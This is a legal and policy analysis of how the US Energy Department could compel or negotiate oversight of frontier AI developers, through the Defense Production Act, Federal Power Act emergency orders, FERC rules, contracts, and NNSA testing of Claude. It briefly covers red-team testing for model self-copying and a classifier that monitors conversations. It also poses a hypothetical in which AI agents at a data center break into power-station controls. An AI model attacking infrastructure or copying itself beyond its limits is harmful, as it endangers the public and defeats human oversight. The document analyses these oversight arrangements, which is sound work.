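The Act came closest to being tested against a frontier AI developer in February 2026, in a dispute that did not involve the Energy Department. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that officials had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to remove these safeguards and to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as essential and the other treated it as a danger. Anthropic refused to remove the safeguards. The Pentagon applied the label and did not invoke the Act, so no court decided whether an order would have been lawful.

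The Pentagon had a respectable textual argument. Section 101(a) lets the President require a company to accept a contract as well as perform it, and Anthropic could supply Claude, since it was already doing so. If a company could avoid the Act by adding a contract clause limiting how the military may use its product, every arms manufacturer could do the same. Officials could also argue that deciding which lawful operations to conduct is the government's job.

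Anthropic could argue that the Act lets a buyer move ahead of other customers but not redesign the product. Commerce's rules, like the Energy Department's, let a company reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regularly established terms of sale, and limits on use are terms of sale. The government might reply that Anthropic's military terms were not regularly established because it negotiated them separately. Anthropic also did not supply anyone with a model retrained to drop its refusals. The company could have raised free speech objections to an order that made its engineers change what the model writes.

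An order to supply the existing model without the contractual limits would have been a close case, but an order to train a new version would have been much weaker, because months of unwanted research can hardly be described as giving one customer's order priority over another's. Section 104 would have added an obstacle if the new version had lacked safeguards on biological weapons for military use. It bars the government from using Title I to make a private company assist with biological warfare capabilities unless the President or a cabinet-level official designated by the President authorizes it.

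These arguments would apply equally if the Energy Department ordered a model for its weapons laboratories. They are of little use to an official who wants a developer to be more careful, because the Pentagon demanded fewer restrictions and more supply. An order to add safeguards for the public's benefit would not be tied to any government purchase.

### Expiry and the House bill

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The 2014 and 2019 renewals lasted five and six years, but the latest extensions have been much shorter. The expiring provisions lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then revived them until January 30, 2026, and in December the annual defense policy law extended them to September 30, 2026.

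A stopgap spending law, H.R. 6500, provided the next extension. The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date to December 11, and the President signed the bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that, as of December 7, negotiators had not agreed on what would follow the stopgap, although they expected to release bills that day. Title I could therefore lapse again within the week.

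Under a 1975 law reprinted in a U.S. Code note, the President's energy power in section 101(c) would survive a lapse of the Act, but in its 1975 form. That version covered "supplies of materials and equipment", and Congress did not add services until 1991. The department might therefore still be able to order steel pipe for an energy project, but it would have a poor argument for ordering an AI service. It is also unclear how the government would punish a refusal, because the criminal penalty in section 103 expires with the rest of Title I.

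H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The bill would also limit the President's use of Title I to addressing a national emergency that he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Currently, he needs only to consider an order necessary or appropriate for national defense. In August, the Congressional Research Service found no Senate companion bill.

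The emergency requirement in H.R. 7688 would matter more for AI than for energy. The energy emergency of January 2025 would probably cover another order like Sable's, but there was no declared emergency about AI when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. Under the bill, the President would have had to declare one or connect the order to an existing emergency. A President can easily declare a national emergency by signing a declaration, but he would have to say publicly what the emergency was.

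## Compelled reporting under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to supply goods and services, while Section 705, in Title VII, lets it require them to answer questions without buying anything first. The Commerce Department used Section 705 in January 2024 to send frontier AI developers a mandatory survey about their largest models. The Energy Secretary can also use this power, but only for the functions under the Act that the President has delegated to the Energy Department.

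### What section 705 allows

Section 705 (50 U.S.C. § 4555) authorizes the President, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to obtain information from any person, require reports and record-keeping, take sworn testimony, and inspect records, "premises or property". The subpoena power in the Department of Energy Organization Act covers only documents and testimony. Under Section 705, officials could also enter a data center, subject to the Fourth Amendment. They might argue that the section lets them examine a model on the company's own machines, but nothing in it lets them take the weights.

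The main limit is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to enforcing or administering the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes gathering information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defense. Before any inquiry begins, a competent official must define its scope and purpose, and the government must be sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data. A developer that has given its test results to CAISI under a voluntary agreement could cite that last condition to resist a second request for them.

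Willfully failing to comply is itself a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, whereas a company that resists an Organization Act subpoena risks punishment only after it disobeys a court order. The government can also ask a district court to order compliance with a Defense Production Act demand. If a company requests confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose its answers unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties. Under the section's text, the power lasts for two years after the Act lapses, although a note in the U.S. Code also refers to the Act's sunset clause.

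### Which officials hold the power

Levin (2025), a Congressional Research Service analyst, told a House subcommittee in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* that the President had delegated this power to the Secretary of Commerce. That is right for studies of industry, but Executive Order 13603, the 2012 order on the Act, delegates section 705 powers more widely. Section 802(a) gives most Title VII powers to the head of each agency "in carrying out the delegated authorities". An agency head can therefore demand information needed for his or her own work under the Act. Section 802(b) confirms that this includes subpoenas for priorities and allocation, financial incentives, and a few other tasks.

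The Energy Secretary is one of these officials for energy priorities and allocation and for the department's loans and purchases under Title III. The White House's *Executive Order No. 14391* (2026) let the Secretary use the section 101(c) energy power without Commerce. It did not mention section 705, but it amended a part of the 2012 order to which the subpoena power already applied, so the Secretary can now issue subpoenas for that work too. The Code also notes a 1974 order that delegates only those of the President's functions under the Act that relate to energy.

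Section 104(d) of the 2012 order directs Commerce to study whether industry can support the national defense, but the list of subpoena powers in section 802(b) omits section 104. A developer might raise this omission as a technical objection. Commerce could answer that the list is not exhaustive and that the department normally sends mandatory surveys, not subpoenas.

### The 2023 order on frontier models

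President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. The duty fell on companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. They had to report:

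- current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm, on subjects including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the model's ability to copy itself.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

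Until Commerce chose its own thresholds, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs fall well short of theoretical speed, so several weeks would be more realistic.

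The order gave the Energy Secretary no role in collecting the reports. Commerce had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence about the thresholds. Section 4.1 separately required the Energy Department to develop tools for evaluating whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. The department could consult private AI laboratories about these tools, but the order did not require any developer to submit a model for testing.

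Another gap in the reporting duty was that it covered test results but did not clearly require developers to run tests. A company that had never checked whether its model could help make a pathogen might have had little to report about that risk.

### What Commerce collected

On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Boak (2024) reported the new requirement three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. The bureau has confirmed that it collected answers, but its account did not name the companies or describe what they said, as one would expect under section 705's confidentiality rule.

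A rule proposed by Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security on September 11, 2024 would have turned a one-time survey into a continuing duty. Each quarter, a company would have reported any training run above 10^26 operations, or any computing cluster above the rule's threshold, that it planned for the next six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. A company that stopped such work would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that compliance would take them a total of 5,000 hours a year, which is modest for companies of their size.

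The bureau said the 10^26 figure was above all or virtually all models then in use, so the rule was mainly aimed at the next generation. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, criticized computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Such a threshold is easy to check in advance, but it measures the computing that went into a model, not what the model can do.

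President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), before the rule had taken effect. The revocation ended the President's instruction to Commerce but did not change section 705 or the 2012 delegation, so Commerce could send developers another survey without a new executive order.

### Whether the Act supports standing reports

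Commerce defended its authority in the proposed rule by arguing that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI models and will depend on them more as the models improve. It said the government therefore needs to know which companies can build the best models, whether those models are reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. On this view, safety tests are relevant to military supply because an unpredictable model is a poor component for a weapon. The bureau also had a long record of surveying other industries for the Defense Department and other agencies. Those surveys routinely ask about research, finances and supply chains, and cover companies with many civilian customers.

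Critics can answer that section 705 exists to help the President administer the Defense Production Act, which is about whether industry can produce what the country needs. Whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen is a public safety question. Commerce tried to connect the two by arguing that the results of tests for such risks would show whether the government needed to invest in defenses against misuse, but that reasoning could bring almost any dangerous product within the Act.

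The section's history gives the critics some support. Notes in the U.S. Code show that the Office of Price Stabilization used it to collect information during the Korean War. That information helped officials run price controls, which the Act authorized until Congress let them lapse in 1953. The Act has no comparable scheme for the safety of commercial products that safety reports could help officials enforce. Levin noted a related complaint from some commentators, who thought the Biden administration's use of the Act for clean energy went beyond what Congress had intended.

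The purpose argument is much stronger than an objection to regular reporting itself. Section 705 expressly mentions regulations, reports and recordkeeping, which all suggest that Congress expected some duties to continue. An opponent could point to the word "studies" in the 2003 amendment and argue that a study must eventually end, but the bureau could reasonably reply that a study of an industry changing this quickly needs updating.

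A court might also treat some questions differently from others. Questions about training plans, computing clusters and the security of weights fit quite easily into an industrial survey. Questions about biological weapons or a model copying itself are harder to defend, although the Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. No court ruled on the January 2024 survey or the quarterly rule, but the survey and most of the rule would probably have survived a challenge.

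H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the Act, would help the critics by limiting the information the government can demand. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) deletes "or appropriate, in his discretion", so the information would have to be necessary, or "essential" for studies of industry. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information would also rise to $100,000.

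### What the Energy Department could demand today

The Energy Secretary could already require developers to answer some questions. If transformers were scarce and the department was deciding which orders to prioritize, it could ask how much electricity each planned data center would need, when it would need it, and what equipment the company had ordered. It might also ask for the dates of large training runs, because they affect electricity demand. The Secretary could not use the same inquiry to obtain the results of model tests related to biological weapons.

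Tests of whether a model can break into the software that runs the power grid are a closer case. The department would have to explain how the results would help it manage energy supplies under the Act. It might say it needed them to judge how many spare parts utilities should receive ahead of other customers. That would be a weak reason for demanding a developer's full test reports, but a narrow request might succeed.

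Title III covers a wider range of subjects. The 2012 White House order lets several agencies, including the Energy Department, commit to buying critical technology and support the use of emerging technologies in security programs, and neither power is confined to energy. If NNSA were considering committing to buy an AI system for its weapons laboratories, the Secretary could plausibly demand information from possible suppliers about reliability and the protection of weights. Before the purchase, the President would ordinarily have to determine that the technology was essential to national defense and that industry could not reasonably be expected to provide it in time. A quarterly demand to every developer, with no purchase under consideration, would look like a pretext.

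The department could more easily ask Commerce for help. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security conducts surveys at the request of other agencies and sometimes adds questions for them, so it could include some from the weapons laboratories. Section 705 does not make clear whether giving the answers to the Energy Department would count as disclosing them. Until Congress deleted it in 1992, a paragraph on price-control records specifically barred disclosure to "another Federal agency", which suggests that the general rule does not bar it.

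The President could also amend the 2012 order to assign the Energy Secretary to study the AI industry. The Secretary would then have the same power as Commerce, with the same doubts about its limits. The Energy Department would probably need White House budget office approval for its questions, as EIA does for its surveys. Commerce had planned to use an approval it already held.

So far the administration has preferred cooperation, as with the voluntary framework in *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The Congressional Research Service describes a related national security memorandum, signed three days later, that directs the Energy Secretary and other officials to work with industry on securing data centers and advanced AI. It suggests this work could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support, none of which requires section 705.

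Others want compulsory reporting restored. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies disclose AI's role in developing new models. Commerce could probably already ask about that in a section 705 survey, since research and development is a standard subject of its surveys.

### Using the answers to stop a release

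Neither section 705 nor the 2024 proposal gave officials the power to approve or reject a model. A company that had answered the bureau's questions could have released its model the same day, even if its answers were alarming.

Section 706 of the Act lets a court issue an injunction against someone who has violated the Act or is about to. If a developer refused to report, the refusal would violate the Act, and a court could order the developer to report. The government might also ask the court to delay the release of the developer's model until it reported, but the release itself would not violate the Act, so Section 706 gives little support for such an order.

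The Energy Department could still use the answers under another law. If they showed that a model revealed Restricted Data, for example, the department could cite them in asking the Attorney General to seek an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act. The department has no comparable law for cyberattacks or pathogens. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, threatened in October 2026 to use export controls against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Commerce Department administers the controls on most commercial technology, so the Energy Department would have to ask Commerce to act.

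## Emergency and regulatory powers over electricity for data centers

The department also has compulsory powers over electricity that do not depend on the Defense Production Act. In an emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order a company to keep running a power plant it wants to close. In January 2026, Secretary Chris Wright used the same power to make data centers in Texas run their backup generators if the grid came close to blackouts. An official seeking leverage over a frontier AI developer might therefore start with its power supply.

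### The emergency power in section 202(c)

In 1935, Congress gave the emergency power in Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to the Federal Power Commission. Most of the commission's electricity work passed in 1977 to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent regulator within the Department of Energy. The emergency power went to the Secretary of Energy instead, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* explains.

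The Secretary can use the power during a war, or after determining that an emergency exists. The U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation* lists the possible causes of an emergency: a sudden increase in demand; a shortage of electricity, power plants, transmission lines, or fuel or water for the plants; "or other causes". An order can require temporary connections between facilities and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy". The Secretary does not have to hold a hearing first. The Department of Energy's *DOE's Use of Federal Power Act Emergency Authority* adds that the Secretary can act without an application from a utility.

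Under the department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the section applies to any "entity" that owns or operates facilities for generating, transmitting or distributing electricity, such as a utility or grid operator. A company with generators at its data center also seems to qualify, although it could argue otherwise because the rule puts the word "utility" in brackets after "private or public corporation". A developer that rents computers in someone else's building owns none of these facilities.

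The 90-day limit on these orders applies only to an order that may conflict with an environmental law, as orders to burn coal or diesel usually may. The Secretary can renew such an order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, after consulting the federal agency responsible for the environmental rule. A company that breaks an environmental rule because it had to obey the order is not liable, even if a court later sets the order aside.

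The penalties for refusing are much heavier under the *Federal Power Act* (1920) than under the Defense Production Act. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per day of violation, before inflation increases, and wilfully violating an order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $25,000 a day. The Act lets "the Commission" impose the civil penalty, but it is unclear whether that now means the Secretary or FERC when the order is an emergency one.

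### Orders to keep power plants open

For most of its history, the department used section 202(c) for short crises such as storms and blackouts. But on May 23, 2025, Wright ordered Consumers Energy to keep running the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, eight days before the company planned to close it. He then issued similar orders for other plants, including coal plants in Washington state, Indiana and Colorado (Jones Day, *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court*, 2026). Utility Dive counted six plants with a total capacity of about 4,300 megawatts and reported that the department had renewed every order when it expired.

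Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and several environmental groups challenged the first Campbell order. The government told the judges in May 2026 that it alone could decide whether an energy emergency existed, according to Inside Climate News. A unanimous D.C. Circuit panel disagreed and vacated the order on September 11 in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026).

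Judge Pillard's opinion requires the department to identify a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply that calls for immediate action. The circumstances must also require action "by DOE in particular", because the Federal Power Act leaves it to the states to decide which power plants to build and close. Michigan's utility regulator and the regional grid operator had both reviewed and approved the plan to replace Campbell. The court noted that section 202(c) comes after two milder provisions, one for voluntary coordination between utilities and one for federal orders that a state or utility requests, and concluded that Congress meant it as a last resort.

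According to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026), the department replied that its orders had prevented blackouts and probably saved hundreds of lives. A spokeswoman said that the Campbell plant had supplied more than 650 megawatts every day from January 21 to February 1, during severe winter storms. Those figures show that the plant was useful in the storms, but not that homes would have lost power without it.

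The ruling had limited immediate effect. The court reviewed only the May 2025 order and the department's two responses to requests for rehearing, according to a brief published by Earthjustice, and later orders had replaced the May order long before the court decided. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reports that the department issued its seventh order for the plant on November 13, by which time keeping the plant open had cost its owner more than $300 million. A group of states led by West Virginia has asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. Unless the full court changes the panel's reading of "emergency," that reading will apply to any later order that reaches the same court, including one aimed at an AI developer.

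So far this authority has mostly helped AI developers. When the President declared an energy emergency in January 2025, he cited growing demand from AI and data centers, and the coal orders keep more electricity on the grid for all users, including AI developers.

### Backup generators at data centers

Wright first applied section 202(c) directly to data centers before Winter Storm Fern. On January 22, 2026, he wrote to grid operators asking them to prepare to use backup generators at large sites. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, requested an order two days later and received it the same evening.

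The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* let ERCOT direct data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites to run their backup generators as a last resort before or while cutting off customers' power. Sites had to comply with such a direction. Hospitals, emergency call centers, water plants, military sites and similar facilities were exempt. The order expired at the end of January 27.

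ERCOT's *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order* (2026) describes how this would have worked. The department gave ERCOT a list of data centers that the order covered, and others with at least 1 megawatt of backup generation could volunteer. If the grid ran short, ERCOT would email the listed companies, and each would have to switch promptly to its own generators. If a generator lacked approval to feed the grid, the company could comply only by using it to meet part of the site's own demand. ERCOT would direct the company, not its local utility, and did not intend the utility to step in if the company disobeyed.

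Similar orders followed for the mid-Atlantic grid operator, PJM, and for Duke Energy in the Carolinas, according to a department release that Awesome Capital reposted as *Energy Dept. Emergency Orders to Stabilize Mid-Atlantic, Carolinas Grids* (2026). On May 18, during unusually hot weather, Wright issued another order for PJM, which lasted three days. In *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026), Gibson Dunn advised data center companies to expect more such orders and allow for them in their contracts.

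These orders are the clearest examples of the department giving compulsory orders to data center owners, some of which train frontier models. They concerned only where the electricity came from. A company with enough generators and fuel could have kept training a model throughout the storm, while one without enough would have had to turn off some computers but could have chosen which ones.

### Proposing rules to FERC

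The Secretary has more lasting influence through section 403 of the Organization Act, which lets the Secretary propose rules on subjects within FERC's jurisdiction and set a reasonable deadline for FERC to act. FERC must take final action on the proposal, but it alone decides what that action is. The Act bars the rest of the department from directing FERC's members.

FERC has used that independence. In September 2017, Energy Secretary Rick Perry proposed a rule that would have paid coal and nuclear plants extra for keeping fuel on site. In January 2018, all five commissioners voted to reject it, including four whom President Trump had appointed.

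In October 2025, Wright used section 403 to propose rules for connecting electricity users of more than 20 megawatts directly to interstate transmission lines. Almost any data center used to train a frontier model would be large enough. The proposal would have made these users pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they needed, and sped up reviews for those that agreed to let the grid operator cut their supply when electricity was short. The main legal difficulty was that states had traditionally controlled how customers connect. Wright argued that connecting to an interstate line was part of the transmission service FERC already regulated, and asked FERC to take final action by April 30, 2026.

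On June 18, FERC issued "show cause" orders instead of adopting the rule. It found that the major grid operators' rules on large users appeared inadequate, and the orders required the operators to defend those existing rules or propose better ones. Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* that Commissioner David LaCerte warned FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, judged that the orders fell short of what the administration wanted, but the Department of Energy (2026) applauded them.

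In October, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan for large users. PJM had wanted to cut supply, when necessary, to those that had not brought matching new power plants to the grid. FERC said this provision intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The grid operators responded to the June orders in November. PJM proposed studying new power plants and new large users together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for users that bring their own generation, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC must now decide whether these changes are good enough.

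The result will affect how soon a developer can open a data center and how much it pays. It may also affect how the computers draw power. Training a large model can make a site's demand rise and fall sharply within seconds. In July 2024, after a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, data centers switched to backup power and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand at once. A rule limiting such swings would clearly relate to grid reliability, even if a developer had to change its training software to comply.

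The Secretary could propose a rule requiring a model to pass a safety test before a data center connects to the grid, but FERC would have no authority to adopt it. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and the Supreme Court held in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016) that its power over wholesale rates extends only to practices that directly affect them. A model's knowledge of pathogens has no effect on the price of electricity or on the grid.

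FERC may become more responsive to the White House, but it would still have only the powers that Congress gave it. *The President and the Power Grid*, a Michigan Law Review essay, describes a shift in control of the grid from expert agencies to the President.

### Cutting power to obtain a safety test

Suppose a developer is training a model at a 500-megawatt data center in Ohio. The site is on private land, so the department cannot impose conditions through a lease. The developer refuses to let a national laboratory test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Wright then uses section 202(c) to order the local utility to stop supplying the data center until the developer agrees to the test.

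The order would fail first because its purpose would be to address a dangerous model, not a shortage of electricity. The Secretary could cite the words "other causes", but they refer to causes of an electricity emergency, and the D.C. Circuit read the whole provision as addressing "a substantial energy supply shortfall". The Secretary could more plausibly find that the data center was straining the grid, since 500 megawatts is a large demand, but would then have to explain why the grid could handle the same demand as soon as the developer accepted a test.

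Section 202(c) is also poorly suited to cutting off anyone's electricity. It lets the Secretary require companies to generate, deliver, exchange and transmit electricity, but does not mention forbidding its use. The government could argue that, in a shortage, an order to deliver electricity to one place necessarily takes it from another. That is a fair reading during a heat wave if the electricity goes to homes and hospitals, but it does not cover an order that leaves the electricity unused.

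The order would bind the utility, which does not control the model and has no power to agree to a test of it. The utility would also face the penalties for disobeying. A developer that rents its computing from a cloud company might not be the utility's customer. A site with its own gas turbines is in some ways more exposed than one that buys all its power, because the Secretary can order the owner of a generator to deliver power to the grid. Such an order would still require a real shortage and would have to end with the emergency.

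State law adds another obstacle. The Federal Power Act leaves retail sales and local distribution largely to the states, and a utility generally has to serve its customers on terms approved by the state regulator. Those terms let it disconnect customers for reasons such as unpaid bills or unsafe equipment. States can also plan for shortages themselves. A 2025 Texas law, for example, requires new sites of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them in an emergency. A valid federal order would override state law, but after the Campbell ruling the department would have to explain why Ohio, its utilities and PJM could not deal with the problem.

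The developer would also claim that the Secretary had acted for an improper purpose, and it would have unusually good evidence. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a new census question because the government's stated reason did not match the real one. The judges had to work out the real reason from internal records. If the Secretary's order made the return of power conditional on the developer accepting a cyber test, the motive would be clear from the order itself. If officials left out that condition and cited only the needs of the grid, the developer could use their earlier requests for the test as evidence.

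The main risk for the developer is delay. It must ask the department for a rehearing before it can challenge the order in an appeals court, and the request does not suspend the order. The Campbell case took almost 16 months from order to judgment. A developer with an idle data center could not wait that long, so it would ask a court for an emergency stay, which it would probably get on these facts. It might still lose several days of training, and some companies would accept the test to avoid that loss.

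The Secretary would have a better case if the model were attacking the grid. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, applies when the President declares in writing that a cyberattack, a physical attack or a similar event endangers the grid. The Secretary can then order emergency measures for up to 15 days, with extensions, and these orders can bind "users" of critical electric infrastructure as well as its owners. If AI agents running at the Ohio site were breaking into the controls of power stations, an order to disconnect the site might well be lawful. An attack by the same agents on a bank or a hospital would not give the Secretary this power unless it also threatened the grid.

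In an ordinary shortage, a lawful order could interrupt a training run without changing what the developer was training. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they could shut down their computers for the worst hours of a heat wave and resume from the last copy when the order expired. They could also move the work to a data center in another region. The order would do even less to prevent the release of a finished model, because publishing the weights takes very little electricity and the order would not cover the computers of people who downloaded them.

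## What the department obtains by contract, lease and voluntary testing

NNSA staff began testing Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in April 2024, although no law required Anthropic to let them. The department gets most of what it has from frontier AI developers through voluntary agreements, offering expertise, money, federal customers or land in return. An agreement can secure more than the department can require by statute, because a company can promise almost anything lawful, including to delay a release. But the company has to want what the department is offering, and most of its promises end with the agreement.

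### Four kinds of agreement

Companies often work with the national laboratories through cooperative research and development agreements. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money. The agreement can specify which model the scientists will test, whether they get the weights or can only use the company's interface, and who sees the results. Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, the government can keep commercially sensitive results confidential for up to five years, which should reassure a developer worried about competitors reading about its model's failures. Either side can normally end the agreement with written notice. A company that leaves loses the laboratory's help but must still protect any secrets it learned.

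An "other transaction" is an agreement outside most of the standard federal rules for contracts and grants. Section 7256(g) of title 42 lets the Secretary use one for research, development and demonstration, on terms the Secretary considers appropriate. The department could pay a developer to build a scientific model and also require it to guard the weights to a set standard, report any theft and admit inspectors. If the developer broke these terms, the department could stop paying, end the agreement and perhaps recover some of the money. A company that never applied for the money would have none of these obligations. The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612* gives applicants for one round of AI research funding a template for such an agreement.

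Procurement contracts come with stronger remedies. A laboratory that buys a model can set security requirements, refuse to pay for a product that does not meet them and end the contract for default. A company that knowingly lies about its security to get paid can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, and the government can bar it from future contracts. But the government usually buys AI models as commercial products, and the standard federal clause for those purchases requires both sides to agree to any change. An official who became worried about a model halfway through such a contract could not add a safety test unless the seller agreed. Often the buyer is the contractor that runs the laboratory, so the department has to impose its terms through that contractor.

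The department can also lease out its land. Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* traces this authority mainly to section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act, and to the Hall Amendment for sites the department is closing or reconfiguring. The Hall Amendment lets the Secretary set lease terms that promote national security or the public interest, which seems broad enough to include a requirement to protect model weights. A lease could also allow inspections and require reports on who uses the computers.

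A tenant cannot move a data center it has built, so losing the lease is a serious threat. But the department would hesitate to evict a company from a project worth billions of dollars over a late report, so a useful lease would also need smaller penalties, such as agreed damages for each breach.

### NNSA's tests and the Claude classifier

A private company has trouble testing a model for nuclear weapons knowledge because the officials who know which answers are dangerous often cannot share that information. Anthropic gave this as its reason for working with NNSA, whose staff spent a year trying to draw harmful answers from Claude in a secure environment. NNSA then gave the company a list of signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could use.

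Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. It announced the classifier on August 21, 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. To protect users' privacy, the company tested it on invented prompts, and NNSA checked the labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300. The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged no harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were right overall.

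These are good results from a small test. Judging by the percentages, nearly three-quarters of the prompts were about weapons and only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of the 80. Anthropic's classifier did raise false alarms on real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about current affairs. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

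Through this work the department learned what information about nuclear weapons one leading developer's models could provide, and it influenced the safeguards but did not gain control over them. Anthropic decides how much of Claude's traffic the classifier monitors, which at first was only part of it, and what to do about the conversations it flags. The company offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but other developers are free to ignore it.

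Anthropic's account of the project does not cover what either side would have done if a model had revealed serious secrets. The company could presumably have stopped the tests, but officials would still have known the results. Unless the agreement restricted how the results could be used, the department could have cited them in asking for an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise it to settle, before testing begins, how officials may use the results.

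### Commercial models at the weapons laboratories

The weapons laboratories are also customers. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists from all three weapons laboratories. That July, Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore was making Claude available to about 10,000 staff. Axios reported in August 2025 that Anthropic and NNSA had spent more than a year looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings.

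OpenAI agreed to put its model's weights on Venado, since the model could not run there otherwise. The department has no clear power to order this. When a laboratory runs a model on a classified network, the developer cannot easily watch what the scientists do with it or cut them off, but the license still determines what they may do. It might allow them to use the model for weapons physics but not to retrain it or give its weights to another agency. The department also receives only the model that the company chose to supply, which may be well behind the one the company is training.

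If a developer declines to renew its license, the laboratory has to find another supplier. A refusal can also hurt the company outside the contract, as it did in February 2026 when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

### The Genesis Mission

The department's largest set of agreements with AI companies is part of the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science. President Trump began the mission on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). Section 5(c) of the order directs the Secretary to develop standard agreements for partners, including ones for sharing data and models. It also calls for policies on who owns inventions, and for strict cybersecurity standards and careful vetting for outsiders who use the mission's data, models and computers.

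These security terms protect the government's assets from its partners. If a developer trained a version of its own model on laboratory data, the department could insist on close protection for that version, but the developer could still choose its own security for the original. The law firm Carlton Fields warned businesses to expect expensive obligations on data and cybersecurity, and limits on their ownership of intellectual property.

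On December 18, 2025, the department announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them, but not Meta. The announcement did not include the terms. Such a memorandum normally records what the two sides intend to do and creates few duties that a court would enforce. The terms also vary. In FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*, the head of Radical AI, a small signatory, described going "back and forth" to customize its text. Anthropic's own announcement mentioned "potential future arrangements" with the department.

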